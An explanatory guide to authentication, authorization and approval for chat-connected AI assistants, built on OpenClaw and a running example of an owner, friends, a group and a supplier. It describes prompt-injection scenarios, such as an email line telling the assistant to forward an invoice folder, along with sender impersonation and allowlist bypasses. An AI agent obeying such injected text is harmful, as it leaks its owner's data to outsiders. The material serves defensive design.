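# Authorization and approval for AI assistants that take messages from untrusted people

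## How a chat-connected assistant works and how its permissions get misused

A chat-connected AI assistant is a program that takes requests from its owner through a messaging service, such as Telegram, WhatsApp or Slack, and carries them out on a computer. A large language model (a system trained to read and produce text, such as Claude or GPT) determines what to do, and the software around the model then runs a command, reads a file or sends an email. Some of these assistants run on the owner's own computer, where they can access the owner's files and passwords.

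Anyone who learns the assistant's address can send it text. The model also reads text that wasn't addressed to it, in emails, web pages and group conversations. So whoever builds or runs such an assistant has to decide who may talk to it, what each person may cause it to do, and which actions should require human approval.

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant of this kind, has a long public record of these decisions going wrong. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) gives its first name as Clawdbot, and OpenClaw's blog post announcing its present name traces it to a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay". Anthropic objected to Clawdbot as a pun on Claude, the name of its AI model. The project became Moltbot in January 2026 and OpenClaw by the end of that month. Between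 31 January and 15 April 2026 it received 470 security advisories, or formal notices of flaws. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, the project's security adviser, Jamieson O'Reilly, concedes that there is "no perfectly secure set-up".

### Mara's assistant

Mara runs an assistant on her home computer. It can read her mailbox, open her files, run commands and send messages. Only her chat account may approve dangerous actions, which makes her the command owner. Four other people can write text that the model reads.

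| Person | Standing | How their words reach the model |
|---|---|---|
| Mara | Owner | Direct message |
| Jonas | A friend whose chat account Mara has admitted, or "paired" | Direct message |
| Lena | Member of a group chat that contains the assistant | Group message |
| A stranger | None | Direct message, if the assistant accepts it |
| A supplier | Sends Mara invoices, has never written to the assistant | An email that the assistant opens while working for Mara |

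The two actions are running backup.py, a script Mara wrote to copy her documents to a second disk, and sending out a folder of invoices. Neither can be judged good or bad by its name alone. The script is harmless as long as the file still contains what Mara put there, and she sends invoices to her accountant every month.

### The path of a message

Suppose Mara is on a train and writes to the assistant on Telegram, asking it to run backup.py.

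Her message first reaches the channel adapter, the software that connects the assistant to one channel (a messaging service). As Suwansathit and colleagues describe it, the adapter collects the message from Telegram, checks the sender's account against an allowlist (a list of permitted accounts), works out which conversation the message belongs to, and hands it to the gateway. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead places access control in a routing layer behind the adapter. In both descriptions, the check applies to an account and happens before the model is involved, so the model can't act on a direct message that fails it.

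The gateway is the central process and runs all the time. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a page of the project's documentation, describes one gateway per machine, which holds every connection to the messaging services and to which the owner's apps and devices also connect. OpenClaw's *Messages* sets out the routine steps for handling an incoming message: the gateway drops duplicates, then joins messages that one person sends in quick succession, then decides what to do if the assistant is busy. Some of this routine handling affects permissions. By default, direct chats share the agent's main session, the stored conversation that gives the model its memory, while each group has its own session. A message that arrives during a run also goes into that run by default instead of waiting for it to end. With both defaults in place, a direct message from Jonas could enter a task that Mara started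 while the task is still running.

Next, OpenClaw assembles the model's input, which is the model's only access to Mara's history and tools. It builds this input for each run from standing instructions, descriptions of installed skills (add-on instruction files), earlier conversation and the new message. In groups, it puts the sender's label in front of the message. It marks quoted replies, forwarded text and chat history as untrusted. These labels are useful, but they are text in the same input, and marking alone does not ensure that the model follows them.

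The package then goes to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers. The model returns either a reply for the user or a tool call, which freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains as structured output naming a tool and its parameters. For Mara's request, the tool call would name the command tool and give "python backup.py" as its parameter. The model doesn't execute the action itself, but it chooses the action based on everything in its input.

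Ordinary code then takes over again. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the software checks the arguments of a tool call against the tool's schema, a description of the fields that the tool accepts, and a plugin can block the call. The schema check concerns only form, so it would accept a command that deletes Mara's documents as readily as one that copies them, since both are well-formed strings.

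Some tools, such as reading a file, run inside the assistant's own process. A shell command can go to a node, a device paired with the gateway on which the assistant can run commands. Mara's home computer is both gateway and node. According to OpenClaw's *Run a node host*, the node enforces approvals. Suwansathit and colleagues divide the node's work into three steps: it compares the command's text with an allowlist, looks up whether an approval exists, and executes the command. The check before execution, whether a rule or a person performs it, is the exec approval. A command that passes runs either inside a container, which isolates it from the rest of the machine, or directly on the machine with full access to Mara's files.

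The script's output goes back to the model, which may call another tool or write an answer. The gateway stores the exchange and sends the answer through the adapter, and Mara reads on her phone that the backup is done.

The adapter checks the account, the schema check covers the form of a tool call, and the node checks the text of a command. These checks leave it largely to the model to determine what a request means and whose wishes it carries out, and the model is the only part of the system that an outsider can try to persuade.

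Counts of advisories tend to miss attacks that work through the model. An advisory records a defect that somebody can report and patch, but when a model follows a hostile sentence in an email, there is no faulty line of code to report. Suwansathit and colleagues sorted all 470 advisories by location and found 121 in the gateway's connections, 119 in the channel adapters, 77 in the rules for commands, and only 11 in what they call the agent context window, meaning everything the model reads. That low count does not show that the model is the smallest of Mara's risks.

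### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that the model receives as data but follows as an instruction. For example, the supplier's email might contain a line telling any AI assistant to forward the invoice folder to a certain address. When Mara asks for a summary of her inbox, the model receives her request and the supplier's line as text in the same input. If the model then produces a tool call that sends the folder, the injection has worked without the supplier needing a password or a bug in the gateway.

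In direct injection, the attacker writes to the assistant, as when the stranger sends a message claiming to be Mara on a new phone. In indirect injection, the attacker leaves text where the assistant will read it while working for somebody else, as the supplier did. The distinction affects where a defence can work. An allowlist of senders stops the stranger but not the supplier, because the assistant reads the supplier's text while working for Mara, who is on the list.

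Writers draw this line in different places. In *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify messages sent through a channel as indirect injection, along with poisoned web pages and documents. Their list of attackers by point of entry is more helpful. It includes the outside user who writes to the assistant (the stranger), the participant who posts hidden instructions in a public channel (Lena), the author of a web page, document or email that the assistant retrieves (the supplier), and another user of a shared system (Jonas). The list also includes the developer of a malicious skill and someone who impersonates a paired device, who have no counterpart in Mara's circle.

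The same sentence in the same group chat can be a direct or an indirect injection, depending on who triggered the run. If Lena addresses the assistant and tells it to send her the invoices, any injection is direct. If she posts the same sentence without addressing the assistant, and Mara asks it an hour later what the group has been discussing, the injection is indirect, because OpenClaw keeps group messages that did not trigger a run and supplies them as context for a later one.

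An assistant can wrongly grant a request even when there is no injection, meaning no instruction hidden in data. Jonas may ask for the invoices under his own name, and the assistant may send them because it has no rule about what he is allowed to receive. Some injections are also harmless, such as an email that gets the assistant to write its summary for Mara in capitals. In the post announcing its name, OpenClaw calls prompt injection "still an industry-wide unsolved problem", which is a good reason to ask what a deceived model would be able to do.

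### The confused deputy

That question is much older than language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, was in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in its own file in SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One day a user named the billing file as the place for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

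Nobody had broken a rule of the operating system. Hardy attributes the fault to a program that runs "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who invokes it and its own licence, and cannot indicate which one it is using for a given write. Such a program becomes a confused deputy when somebody who lacks its authority leads it to use that authority for them.

An assistant that holds its owner's credentials fits the description closely. Mara's files and accounts take the place of the licence, and a sender's request takes the place of the file name. If a stranger who cannot open the invoice folder talks the assistant into sending it, every file permission on the computer has worked as designed, because the process that opened the folder had the right to do so. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* acknowledges that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority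 to use them.

Tymshare's first fix was a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" by declaring, for each file, whether it was using its own licence or the user's rights. Under the user's rights, the write to the billing file would have failed. Hardy soon found that some programs needed more than two hats, and that the scheme was hard to extend beyond files.

The repair also falls short for Mara in another way. The compiler's programmers could tell which write was for statistics and which was for the user, since each had its own place in the code. A tool call doesn't carry that information. After ten messages and three opened files, there may be no clear answer as to whose wish it carries out. Even with a perfect record of who started the run, switching hats would refuse the stranger but not the supplier. Mara started the run, and she may send her own invoices to anyone she likes,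 so a call made strictly on her authority succeeds.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold one for its statistics file, and the user would give it another for the output file, so the compiler would not need to check any file names. GNU's *Confused deputy* explains that the problem can arise when designation and authorization are separate. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security company's blog post, recommends the same remedy for AI agents. In Mara's case, a request to summarise her inbox would give the run a right to read mail but not to send anything. Even if the supplier's line completely deceived the model, the run could not send any invoices. Deciding which rights to grant is harder for a vaguer request, such as "Sort out the invoices", and if the model decides after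 reading the email, the supplier can influence the decision.

### Authentication, authorization and approval

People confuse authentication, authorization, and approval, which causes many problems. Authentication establishes who the other party is. Authorization is the rule that determines what that party may cause to happen. Approval is a person's consent to one particular action.

A system can get any of them right and still fail at the others. Identifying Jonas's account beyond doubt doesn't establish whether Jonas may run backup.py. Authentication itself can also be weak. OpenClaw's gateway accepts a shared secret from the apps and devices that connect to it, but this proves only that the other party has the secret. OpenClaw therefore requires each device to present its own identity and sign a challenge, and a new device must also be paired.

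The documentation's name for that last step, "pairing approval", can mislead. In the terms used here, pairing is authorization, because it admits a party from then on. It also doesn't always require anyone's consent, since the gateway can automatically admit a connection from the same machine.

Approval, in turn, does not replace authorization. Mara may run her own script whenever she wants, but there can still be good reason to ask her first, because a request that appears to come from her may have begun as a line in an email. Jonas may have no right to run the script, but Mara can approve one backup at his request without approving the next. Her approval also depends on the other two notions, because somebody has to establish that it came from her, and a rule has to give her the authority to approve. Without that rule, Jonas could ask for the backup and then approve it himself.

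The supplier is again the difficult case, because he never connects to anything and so is never authenticated. The run belongs to Mara, whom the system has correctly identified and who is allowed to send invoices. If her assistant can send mail and the model has been tricked, an approval may be the only remaining check that can keep the folder from reaching the supplier, and it helps only if the request on Mara's phone shows where the folder is going.

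When Mara paired Jonas, did she agree to let him use her computer, or only talk to her assistant? Should Lena, whom Mara never admitted by name, have less access than Jonas, and does it matter whether Mara is in the group? What proof would the stranger need to pass for Mara on a new phone, and who could change the settings that keep him out? Can Mara rely on the model to refuse him? If she approves backup.py at noon and the file changes a minute later, what has she approved? If an approval request appears in the group chat, may Lena answer it? Once the supplier's sentence is in the same input as Mara's own, what in the system still shows that she did not write it?

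## Trust boundaries: who shares the assistant's authority

A trust boundary surrounds the parties that a system treats as trusting one another. Its controls have to stop people who are trying to get across it, but the system doesn't have to protect the people inside from each other. To find out who is inside, Mara can ask who could read her mail or run backup.py through the assistant if they really tried.

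Chat threads, sessions and guardrails are not trust boundaries, though they are easy to mistake for them. A chat thread is a conversation as it appears in the messaging app. Jonas sees only his own thread with the assistant, so it feels private. But under the defaults in OpenClaw's *Security*, an agent that can send messages can send them to other conversations and channels, so a request that Jonas makes on Telegram can lead to a WhatsApp message to someone else.

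Mara's and Jonas's threads share one session, the agent's stored conversation, unless Mara changes the default. She can give each sender a separate session, which OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists* recommends for an inbox that several people use. Separate sessions keep Jonas's questions out of Mara's conversation, but the assistant has the same files and passwords in both.

Separate sessions don't keep the histories secret either. By default, any OpenClaw agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox (an isolated environment for running tools) can list, read and search every session on the gateway, and send messages into them. The session key identifies a session and routes messages to it, but doesn't restrict who can access it.

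A guardrail is a control that reduces mistakes, but its makers do not claim it will stop a determined attacker. OpenClaw's maintainers classify exec approvals as guardrails. An approval can catch a command that Mara did not mean to run, but it does not give Jonas a separate part of the computer.

### The argument for one boundary per gateway

OpenClaw draws its trust boundary around the whole gateway. The people inside may be a single operator or a team whose members trust one another, and anyone who can edit the gateway's settings counts as a trusted operator. The project does not support one gateway for people who distrust each other. Its reasons are spread over several pages of documentation, but together they make a short argument:

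1. An agent's tools run under one set of credentials, whoever is asking.
2. The model cannot reliably keep the people who write to it apart.
3. So anyone whose text reaches the model may be able to use those credentials.
4. People who distrust each other therefore need separate gateways with separate credentials, ideally on separate machines.

The claim about credentials looks weaker once Mara sets tool rules for individual senders. OpenClaw can limit the tools available in a turn based on which account started it. It gets the account from the channel adapter, not the message text, so Jonas can't gain Mara's tool access by signing as her. If she denies him the command tool, a run he starts cannot execute backup.py, even if he persuades the model to try.

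But the rule depends on who makes the request, not on who wrote the text in the prompt. Suppose Jonas writes in the shared session that the assistant should run a certain script the next time Mara asks for anything. His own run can't execute the script, but Mara's next run has the command tool and his message in its history. The maintainers accordingly describe these rules as an extra layer that does not authenticate the rest of the prompt. Any tools Jonas keeps also work with Mara's permissions, so if he may read files, he can read hers. Withholding every tool from him and giving him his own session would close most of these routes, provided that Mara's agent doesn't read his session.

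Other projects show that sharing tools and credentials is a design choice. Moltis, another chat-based assistant, by default denies all tools to any turn outside an operator's direct chat, and adding a sender to an allowlist does not change this. Under that default, Jonas and Lena could talk to the assistant but not use Mara's tools. GoClaw, a rewrite of OpenClaw in the programming language Go, goes further. Its developers say it provides separate workspaces, sessions and encrypted keys for each user of one gateway, though this is their own description and not a test result. If the description is accurate, the claim about credentials doesn't hold for GoClaw, and the remaining argument for separate gateways is that one program still handles everybody's keys.

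The claim about the model has better support. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, trace indirect injection to OpenClaw adding outside content to the model's input without properly separating untrusted data from instructions. They also describe attacks that forge role markers to blur the difference between user messages, the assistant's earlier replies and tool output. OpenClaw strips the common markers from outside content, which blocks those attacks but does not prevent ordinary persuasion. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, adds that persistent sessions let an attacker shift the conversation gradually, and rates this threat High.

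None of this measures how often a current model confuses one sender with another. OpenClaw's *Team setup* advises teams to use a recent, strong model because such models resist injection substantially better. Even rare failures matter, though, because someone inside the boundary can try many times, and one success may be enough to get the invoice folder sent.

Even a model that could not be tricked would sometimes have to guess who wrote a sentence, because the software does not always keep a reliable record of it. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* describes the attribution of turns to senders as best-effort, since messages can join a run already under way. OpenClaw's participant history records that a person prompted a session, but not which words were theirs.

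### Separate gateways and separate machines

Giving Jonas his own agent on Mara's gateway is not enough to separate his authority from hers. OpenClaw supports several agents on one gateway and recommends separate agents for projects that should not share files or memory. However, these agents run under the same gateway process and, by default, can read each other's sessions. Mara can restrict that access, but an operator of the gateway still has authority over all of its agents.

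Tenants are people or organisations that share a hosting service but do not trust one another. The maintainers' solution is to give each tenant a complete OpenClaw instance, which OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* calls a cell. Each cell is a gateway in a container with its own stored data, credentials, workspace and channel accounts. If tenants shared a channel account, a common component would have to determine which tenant each message belonged to, and a mistake there would cross the boundary between tenants.

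How much isolation gateways need depends on who distrusts whom. Two gateways that run under the same operating-system account can reach the same files, so they are barely isolated from each other. Containers protect tenants from each other but not from whoever runs the host, who can read the data in every cell. The maintainers suggest stronger containers or small virtual machines for tenants with higher risks, and separate machines with separate administrators for tenants who don't trust the same host operator. If Mara set up a cell for Jonas on her computer, it could keep him from accessing her files, but she could still read the data in his cell.

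*ADR-002* (2026), a design record for a third-party system that hosts OpenClaw, describes the same choice between isolating sessions in one gateway and running a gateway per tenant. The project team chose separate gateways, and its considerations included customers' compliance requirements, uneven loads and the need to contain failures. Separate gateways can therefore be useful even when nobody suspects one tenant of attacking another.

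Separation has drawbacks too. A gateway that cannot access Mara's files cannot run her backup for Jonas, and each further gateway needs its own setup and updates. Separation also doesn't protect against the supplier, whose email would reach Mara's gateway even if nobody else could message it.

### Groups, teams and OpenClaw 2.0

People put these assistants in group chats and offices, and OpenClaw increasingly helps them do it. TechSpot reported that the project released version 2026.8.1, under the name OpenClaw 2.0, at the end of August 2026. The release added shared cloud sessions, in which several people can work with the same agent and take over from each other. In the announcement, OpenClaw says its own team had no way to bring a colleague into a task without losing the assistant's context, and invites users to go "multiplayer with your family or team". Steinberger says the team now builds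 OpenClaw through one shared agent that "knows what everyone's working on" (InfoQ, 2026).

United Nations University argues that OpenClaw's single-user design suits a personal assistant on one's own machine but becomes a "security failure at organizational scale". Its main concern is that the default shared session can expose one person's history, files and keys to another. OpenClaw's developers can hardly treat shared use as a user's mistake, since they advertise sharing.

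The maintainers reply that the boundary was never limited to one person. OpenClaw's security guidance of May 2026 already accepted an assistant shared by a company team, as long as the team used it only for business, on a dedicated machine without anyone's personal accounts. Version 2.0 offers named operator roles, which limit the sessions a signed-in person can open, the agents they can use and the actions they can take. The maintainers call these roles collaboration guardrails. A role can only narrow what a person's login already allows, and OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* notes that the limits are off until someone configures them. Customers or organisations that distrust each other should still have separate gateways.

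This reply is consistent, and it works well for a small team that would share passwords anyway. It works less well where trust is partial. Mara may be sure that Jonas would never harm her and still not want him to read her mail. An honest colleague inside the boundary can also cause harm by pasting in a document with a hidden instruction or by losing control of a chat account to someone dishonest.

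The team guide allows for people who are not fully trusted. Its example configuration includes a guest who can read other people's shared sessions but must work in a sandbox, with a private workspace and, by default, no network access. The guide separately mentions inviting guests from outside the team. Such guests don't fit easily into what it describes as a group of people who "already trust each other". The sandbox keeps the guest away from the host but does not hide the shared sessions, which can include tool output.

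### What counts as a vulnerability

A vulnerability is a way to make a system do something its security rules forbid, so identifying one requires knowing the rules. OpenClaw does not promise to keep Jonas and Mara apart on one gateway, so his being able to read her history is not by itself a vulnerability, and the maintainers close reports that assume hostile users on a shared gateway. They also close reports of prompt injection that does not bypass a policy, login or sandbox. For example, they would close a report that the supplier's email got the model to send the invoice folder using tools Mara had allowed.

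The maintainers admit that nobody has solved prompt injection, so they advise users to decide first who can talk to the assistant, then where it can act, and to assume that the model can be manipulated. On that view, a report that someone fooled the model describes a known problem and gives the project nothing specific to fix. A report that a fooled model got past a check does identify something to fix, because the check should have held whatever the model did.

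OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a guard meant to stop the model from changing protected settings. The guard relied on a hand-written list of forbidden settings, which became incomplete as the software grew. A model influenced by injected text could therefore make lasting changes to how commands run or where credentials go, if it had access to the owner-only settings tool. Although the attack began with injection, a programmer could fix the incomplete list.

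Permission limits inside one gateway can also matter. OSV's *CVE-2026-35621* (2026) describes a flaw, rated 7.1 out of 10 (High), that let a connection with ordinary write permission change who could message the assistant, a power reserved for administrators. Code that lets others make a change it reserves for administrators is faulty, even though OpenClaw's documentation describes these permissions, called operator scopes, as only a guardrail within one trusted group.

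Critics can accept that distinction and still object to the results. Wang and colleagues treat injection as one of the main threats to OpenClaw because a misled model can run commands on the owner's machine. In the trusted single-operator setup, OpenClaw by default runs commands on the host without asking for approval, which the maintainers defend as a deliberate choice for convenience. An injected command therefore bypasses no approval check, and the project would close a report of the attack as requiring no action even if Mara lost all her documents.

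The project also sets its own rules, and it has changed them. In February 2026, OSV's *GHSA-6hf3-mhgc-cm65* (2026) listed overly broad access between sessions as a medium-severity flaw, with a score of 6.9. The fix added a visibility setting that by default limited an agent to its own session and those it had started. The default now allows access across the whole gateway again, and the maintainers list complaints about it among the findings they close. Similarly, in May the installer gave each sender a separate session unless the user had chosen otherwise, but it now leaves everyone in the shared one.

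In fairness to the maintainers, the February entry rated the practical risk as low for a single agent or a trusted group, and users can still choose the narrower setting. The maintainers' rule about injection is a sensible way to sort reports but a poor guide to whether an installation is safe. The February advisory shows that the project can treat a risky default as a flaw in its own right. The critics' strongest argument is that it should treat commands that run without approval the same way.

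### Where Jonas and Lena stand

When Mara paired Jonas, she brought him inside the trust boundary. If her assistant has its usual tools and default settings, he can ask it to run backup.py or send him the invoices, and no rule in the software distinguishes his request from hers. She may have meant only to let him ask questions, but pairing does not record that limit.

The right setup depends on how far she trusts him. If she would leave him alone at her unlocked computer, the default settings require little more trust than that. If she trusts his intentions but wants some privacy, she can give him his own session, limit what agents can read across sessions, and withhold the command and file tools from him. These measures will prevent most accidents. If she thinks he might try to get at her files, she should give him a separate gateway with different credentials, or no access.

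If Mara lets any member of the group address the assistant, Lena shares the authority of the agent that answers there, even though the setting doesn't name her. So do Jonas and anyone who joins the group later. The maintainers consider this normal for a private room of family, friends or colleagues, but advise a list of permitted senders where strangers can join.

Such a list stops Lena from starting a run, but it doesn't by itself keep her messages from reaching the model. By default, OpenClaw passes along quoted replies and earlier messages even when their writers are not on the list. If Mara replies to one of Lena's messages and asks the assistant to handle it, Lena's text enters a run that has Mara's authority. Mara can have the gateway filter out text from unlisted senders, but the assistant will then miss part of the conversation. For a group like this one, Mara would do better to use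 a separate agent with few tools and no access to her mail, and to run it on its own gateway if she doesn't trust everyone in the group.

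## Sender identity and pairing

Mara brought Jonas inside her trust boundary when she paired his chat account. OpenClaw pairs chat accounts and devices through separate procedures, which grant very different amounts of access. Both rely on the gateway identifying the other party correctly, and many of OpenClaw's security advisories concern cases where it did not.

### How a chat account gets in

Suppose Jonas finds the assistant on Telegram and asks it for Mara's holiday photos. The channel adapter passes on his Telegram account number, which isn't on the allowlist for direct messages. So the gateway keeps his message from the model, and the assistant replies with an eight-character code. According to OpenClaw's *Pairing*, the code is valid for an hour, and Jonas won't get another if he writes again within that hour.

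Jonas gives the code to Mara. At her computer, she enters a command with the channel name and the code, and the gateway adds his account to the allowlist. From then on, his direct messages reach the model. If the gateway has no command owner yet, the command also makes his account the command owner, so Mara should pair her own account first.

Mara can also approve a request in the Control UI, the gateway's settings page in her browser, without typing the code. The page lists the waiting requests with each sender's ID and other details. She can dismiss a request there too, but the sender can ask again later.

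An approval covers one of the assistant's accounts on one channel. Jonas would need another approval to write to the assistant on WhatsApp, or to reach a second Telegram bot that Mara runs on the same gateway.

### The four policies for direct messages

Pairing is one of four policies that an owner can set for each channel.

| Policy | What happens when an unknown account writes | Who can use direct messages |
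|---|---|---|
| Pairing | The sender gets a code, and the model doesn't see the message | Accounts that the owner has approved or listed |
| Allowlist | The gateway blocks the message and sends no code | Accounts that the owner has listed |
| Open | The assistant answers | Anyone, if the list contains the wildcard "*" |
| Disabled | The gateway ignores the message | Nobody |

Pairing and allowlist policies both keep a stranger's text from reaching the model, but they differ in how Mara gets the right entry for her list. Under the allowlist policy, she has to find Jonas's account number herself, and she may be tempted to enter his username instead. Pairing takes the number from his message, but it also lets any stranger send her a pairing request.

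Most channels that support direct messages use pairing by default, but OpenClaw's *Security and access control* warns that a few workplace channels have different defaults. ClickClack, for example, admits every member of the workspace.

The open policy admits everyone only if Mara's list also contains the wildcard. If she selects "open" but the list still names particular accounts, the gateway admits only those accounts. The wildcard also lets strangers use the channel's slash commands (short instructions that start with a slash), unless she sets a separate list for commands.

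Under the allowlist policy, an upgrade could previously leave an owner with an empty list, and the gateway would then drop every direct message without explanation. OpenClaw now rejects an allowlist policy with an empty list as a configuration error, according to release notes in NewReleases' *npm openclaw 2026.2.26*.

### Direct messages and groups

OpenClaw keeps separate lists for groups, so pairing alone doesn't entitle a sender to give the assistant orders in a group. These lists determine which groups the assistant responds in and which members can start a run there. The gateway checks them before it checks whether a message mentions the assistant, so an unlisted member can't get around them by replying to one of the assistant's messages.

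Direct messages and groups have separate approvals because different people see the answers. When Jonas asks a question in a direct message, normally only he sees the answer, but in a group, Lena and everyone else can read it. Mara agreed to a private conversation and may not want the assistant to answer him in front of others. If she does, she can add him to the group's list, or create a named set of senders and use it for both direct messages and the group.

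In February 2026, OpenClaw's software did not keep the lists for direct messages and groups separate. Accounts that an owner had approved for direct messages also passed the check for groups, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jv6r-27ww-4gw4* (2026). The flaw affected several channels, including Signal and BlueBubbles, which connects the assistant to Apple's iMessage. GitLab's *GHSA-25pw-4h6w-qwvm* (2026) rates the BlueBubbles case 4.3 out of 10 (Medium) because the sender gained no extra control over the host machine.

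This happened because adapters combined the two lists in their own code. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25407*, the developers removed that code, added tests across channels, and set up an automatic check that blocks changes that would mix the lists again. The check matters most for a project with many adapters, because the author of a new adapter may not know about the old mistake.

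### Could someone guess a code?

Pairing codes use capital letters and digits, without the four characters that people easily confuse (0, O, 1 and I). That leaves 32 symbols, so the number of possible codes is

32⁸ = (2⁵)⁸ = 2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776,

or about 1.1 trillion. Each channel account can have at most three pending requests, so a random guess matches one of them with a probability of at most 3/2⁴⁰, or about one in 366 billion. Someone who could test 300 guesses a second would get through 1.08 million in an hour, with roughly a one in 340,000 chance of success. Even if three requests were always pending, the first match would take about 39 years on average.

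A stranger receives a code but has nowhere to enter it or try guesses, because only someone with control of the gateway can approve a request. Anyone with that control can list the pending requests and doesn't need to guess. The code's length mainly keeps Mara from approving the wrong request through a typing error, since a mistyped code is very unlikely to match somebody else's request.

The three-request limit prevents strangers from flooding her with requests. It also means that three strangers can keep Jonas waiting, because the gateway ignores further requests until a place becomes free.

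### Approving the wrong person

The stranger's best chance is to get Mara to approve his code. If he knows that Jonas plans to try the assistant, he can open a Telegram account with Jonas's name and photo and send her the code from there. That message is no evidence that he is Jonas, because it comes from the account she is trying to identify.

Having Jonas read her the code in person is safer, but it can still fail. The stranger could request a code and send it to Jonas, claiming that Mara's assistant had issued it for Jonas. Jonas would read it to Mara in good faith, and she would approve the stranger's account. She can prevent this by asking Jonas whether the assistant sent the code in his own chat with it, or by comparing the sender ID in the request with his account's ID. Comparing the IDs matters even more in the Control UI, where she can approve a request without hearing a code from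 anyone.

A correct approval can also become wrong later. The code expires after an hour, but the approval stays in effect. If someone takes over Jonas's Telegram account next year, the adapter will report the same account number, and the gateway will let the messages through. Mara would have to learn of the theft some other way and remove the account from her list.

Pairing establishes that a messaging service attributed a message to a particular account, and that someone who controls the gateway agreed to let that account write to the assistant. It doesn't establish the account holder's name, who is using the account now, who wrote the text it sends, or what the assistant's owner wants the account holder to be able to do.

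Suppose a stranger claims to be Mara on a new phone. He is writing from a different Telegram account, so he gets a pairing code, and his story never reaches the model, however convincing it is. To get through, he needs either access to Mara's account or approval from someone who controls the gateway. The real Mara needs no new pairing, because she can log in to her existing account, which keeps its number.

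### The study of 470 advisories

All of this assumes that the gateway correctly identifies the account that sent a message. Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University show how often that assumption failed. They classified the advisories by component and by attack technique, and for selected advisories they compared the code before and after the fix.

The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February 2026. Another 150 followed later that month, while the project was still merging fixes for the first group, and 247 more arrived between March and 15 April. The researchers compared the full set with a February snapshot of 190 advisories.

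| Component | February snapshot | Full set, April | Share of full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for commands | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool calls | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container isolation | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
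| Connection to the model provider | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

Channel adapters had the largest increase in both number and share, partly because there were 15 of them, each with its own code for checking senders, so one misunderstanding could produce many advisories. The figures also depend on where researchers chose to look, and they don't measure how much harm each flaw could do. The gateway's connections account for the most serious findings, with 7 rated Critical and 47 rated High.

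Suwansathit and colleagues closely examined the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot. In 13 of them, an adapter identified people by names that can change. Another 10 concerned failures to check where an incoming message came from, and 12 involved adapters that leaked credentials or passed harmful content to the model. The 84 later channel advisories have no such breakdown. The researchers attribute the large channel total to a single recurring cause, changeable names, but they found this cause in only 37 percent of the advisories they examined closely.

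### Changeable names and permanent identifiers

Messaging services usually give an account several labels, some for people to read, such as a display name or username, and some for software, such as a permanent account number assigned by the service. Account holders can change their display names and usernames, so an allowlist is only reliable if it identifies senders by a permanent label.

Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organisations can run on their own servers, sends both a permanent user ID and a display name with each message. OpenClaw's plugin accepted a match on either one. If Mara had listed the user ID "jonas", anyone who changed their display name to "jonas" would also have passed. OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (Critical), but the flaw affected only people who had installed the optional plugin.

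The developers fixed the flaw by removing the comparison with display names. They had included it deliberately, as a convenience. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the project's tests checked that a listed name would be let in, but no test covered a different person using that name.

The flaw was less obvious in Telegram, where no two accounts can hold the same username at once. But when a user gives up a username, someone else can claim it. An owner who listed "@jonas" would be trusting whoever held that name when a message arrived. OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) rates this flaw 6.9 (Medium). An attacker has to wait for a listed username to become available, whereas on Nextcloud he could simply choose a listed display name.

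Since version 2026.2.14, OpenClaw has accepted only numeric IDs in Telegram allowlists. That change alone would have locked out anyone listed by username, so the developers added a warning to the security audit and a repair tool that looks up the ID for each listed username on Telegram. The tool can only find the account that holds the username at the time of the repair. If "@jonas" had already passed to a stranger, the tool would replace the username with the stranger's permanent ID. An owner with old entries should check the results or pair those people again.

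Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the main problem was having each adapter's author decide separately which label to trust, rather than the individual programmers themselves. Many chose the readable label. The researchers recommend requiring every adapter to identify senders through one shared function, which they claim would have prevented all 13 flaws. That may be too optimistic, since someone would still have to tell the function which of a service's labels is permanent, but there would be a single place to review that choice.

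Later events support their recommendation. Discord was among the services affected in February. Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a security company's copy of a later advisory, describes another flaw that let Discord display names match allowlist entries. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.5.7. In July, GitLab's *GHSA-w5ww-7chg-mxcq* (2026) reported a different mistake in the Telegram adapter. When a user pressed certain interactive buttons, the software could mark them as authorized before checking the list of people allowed to use commands, a flaw that permanent identifiers would not prevent.

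Even identifiers that software treats as permanent can pass to someone else. OpenClaw's example configuration lists WhatsApp users by phone number, and phone companies reassign numbers that customers give up. If Jonas gets a new number, Mara should add it to her list and remove the old one.

### Checking where a message came from

A permanent account number is useful only if the messaging service supplied it. Some services deliver messages through a webhook, an internet address to which the service sends a request whenever somebody writes to the assistant. The request contains the sender's account number. If the adapter doesn't check that the request came from the service, an outsider who can reach the address can forge a message with Jonas's number.

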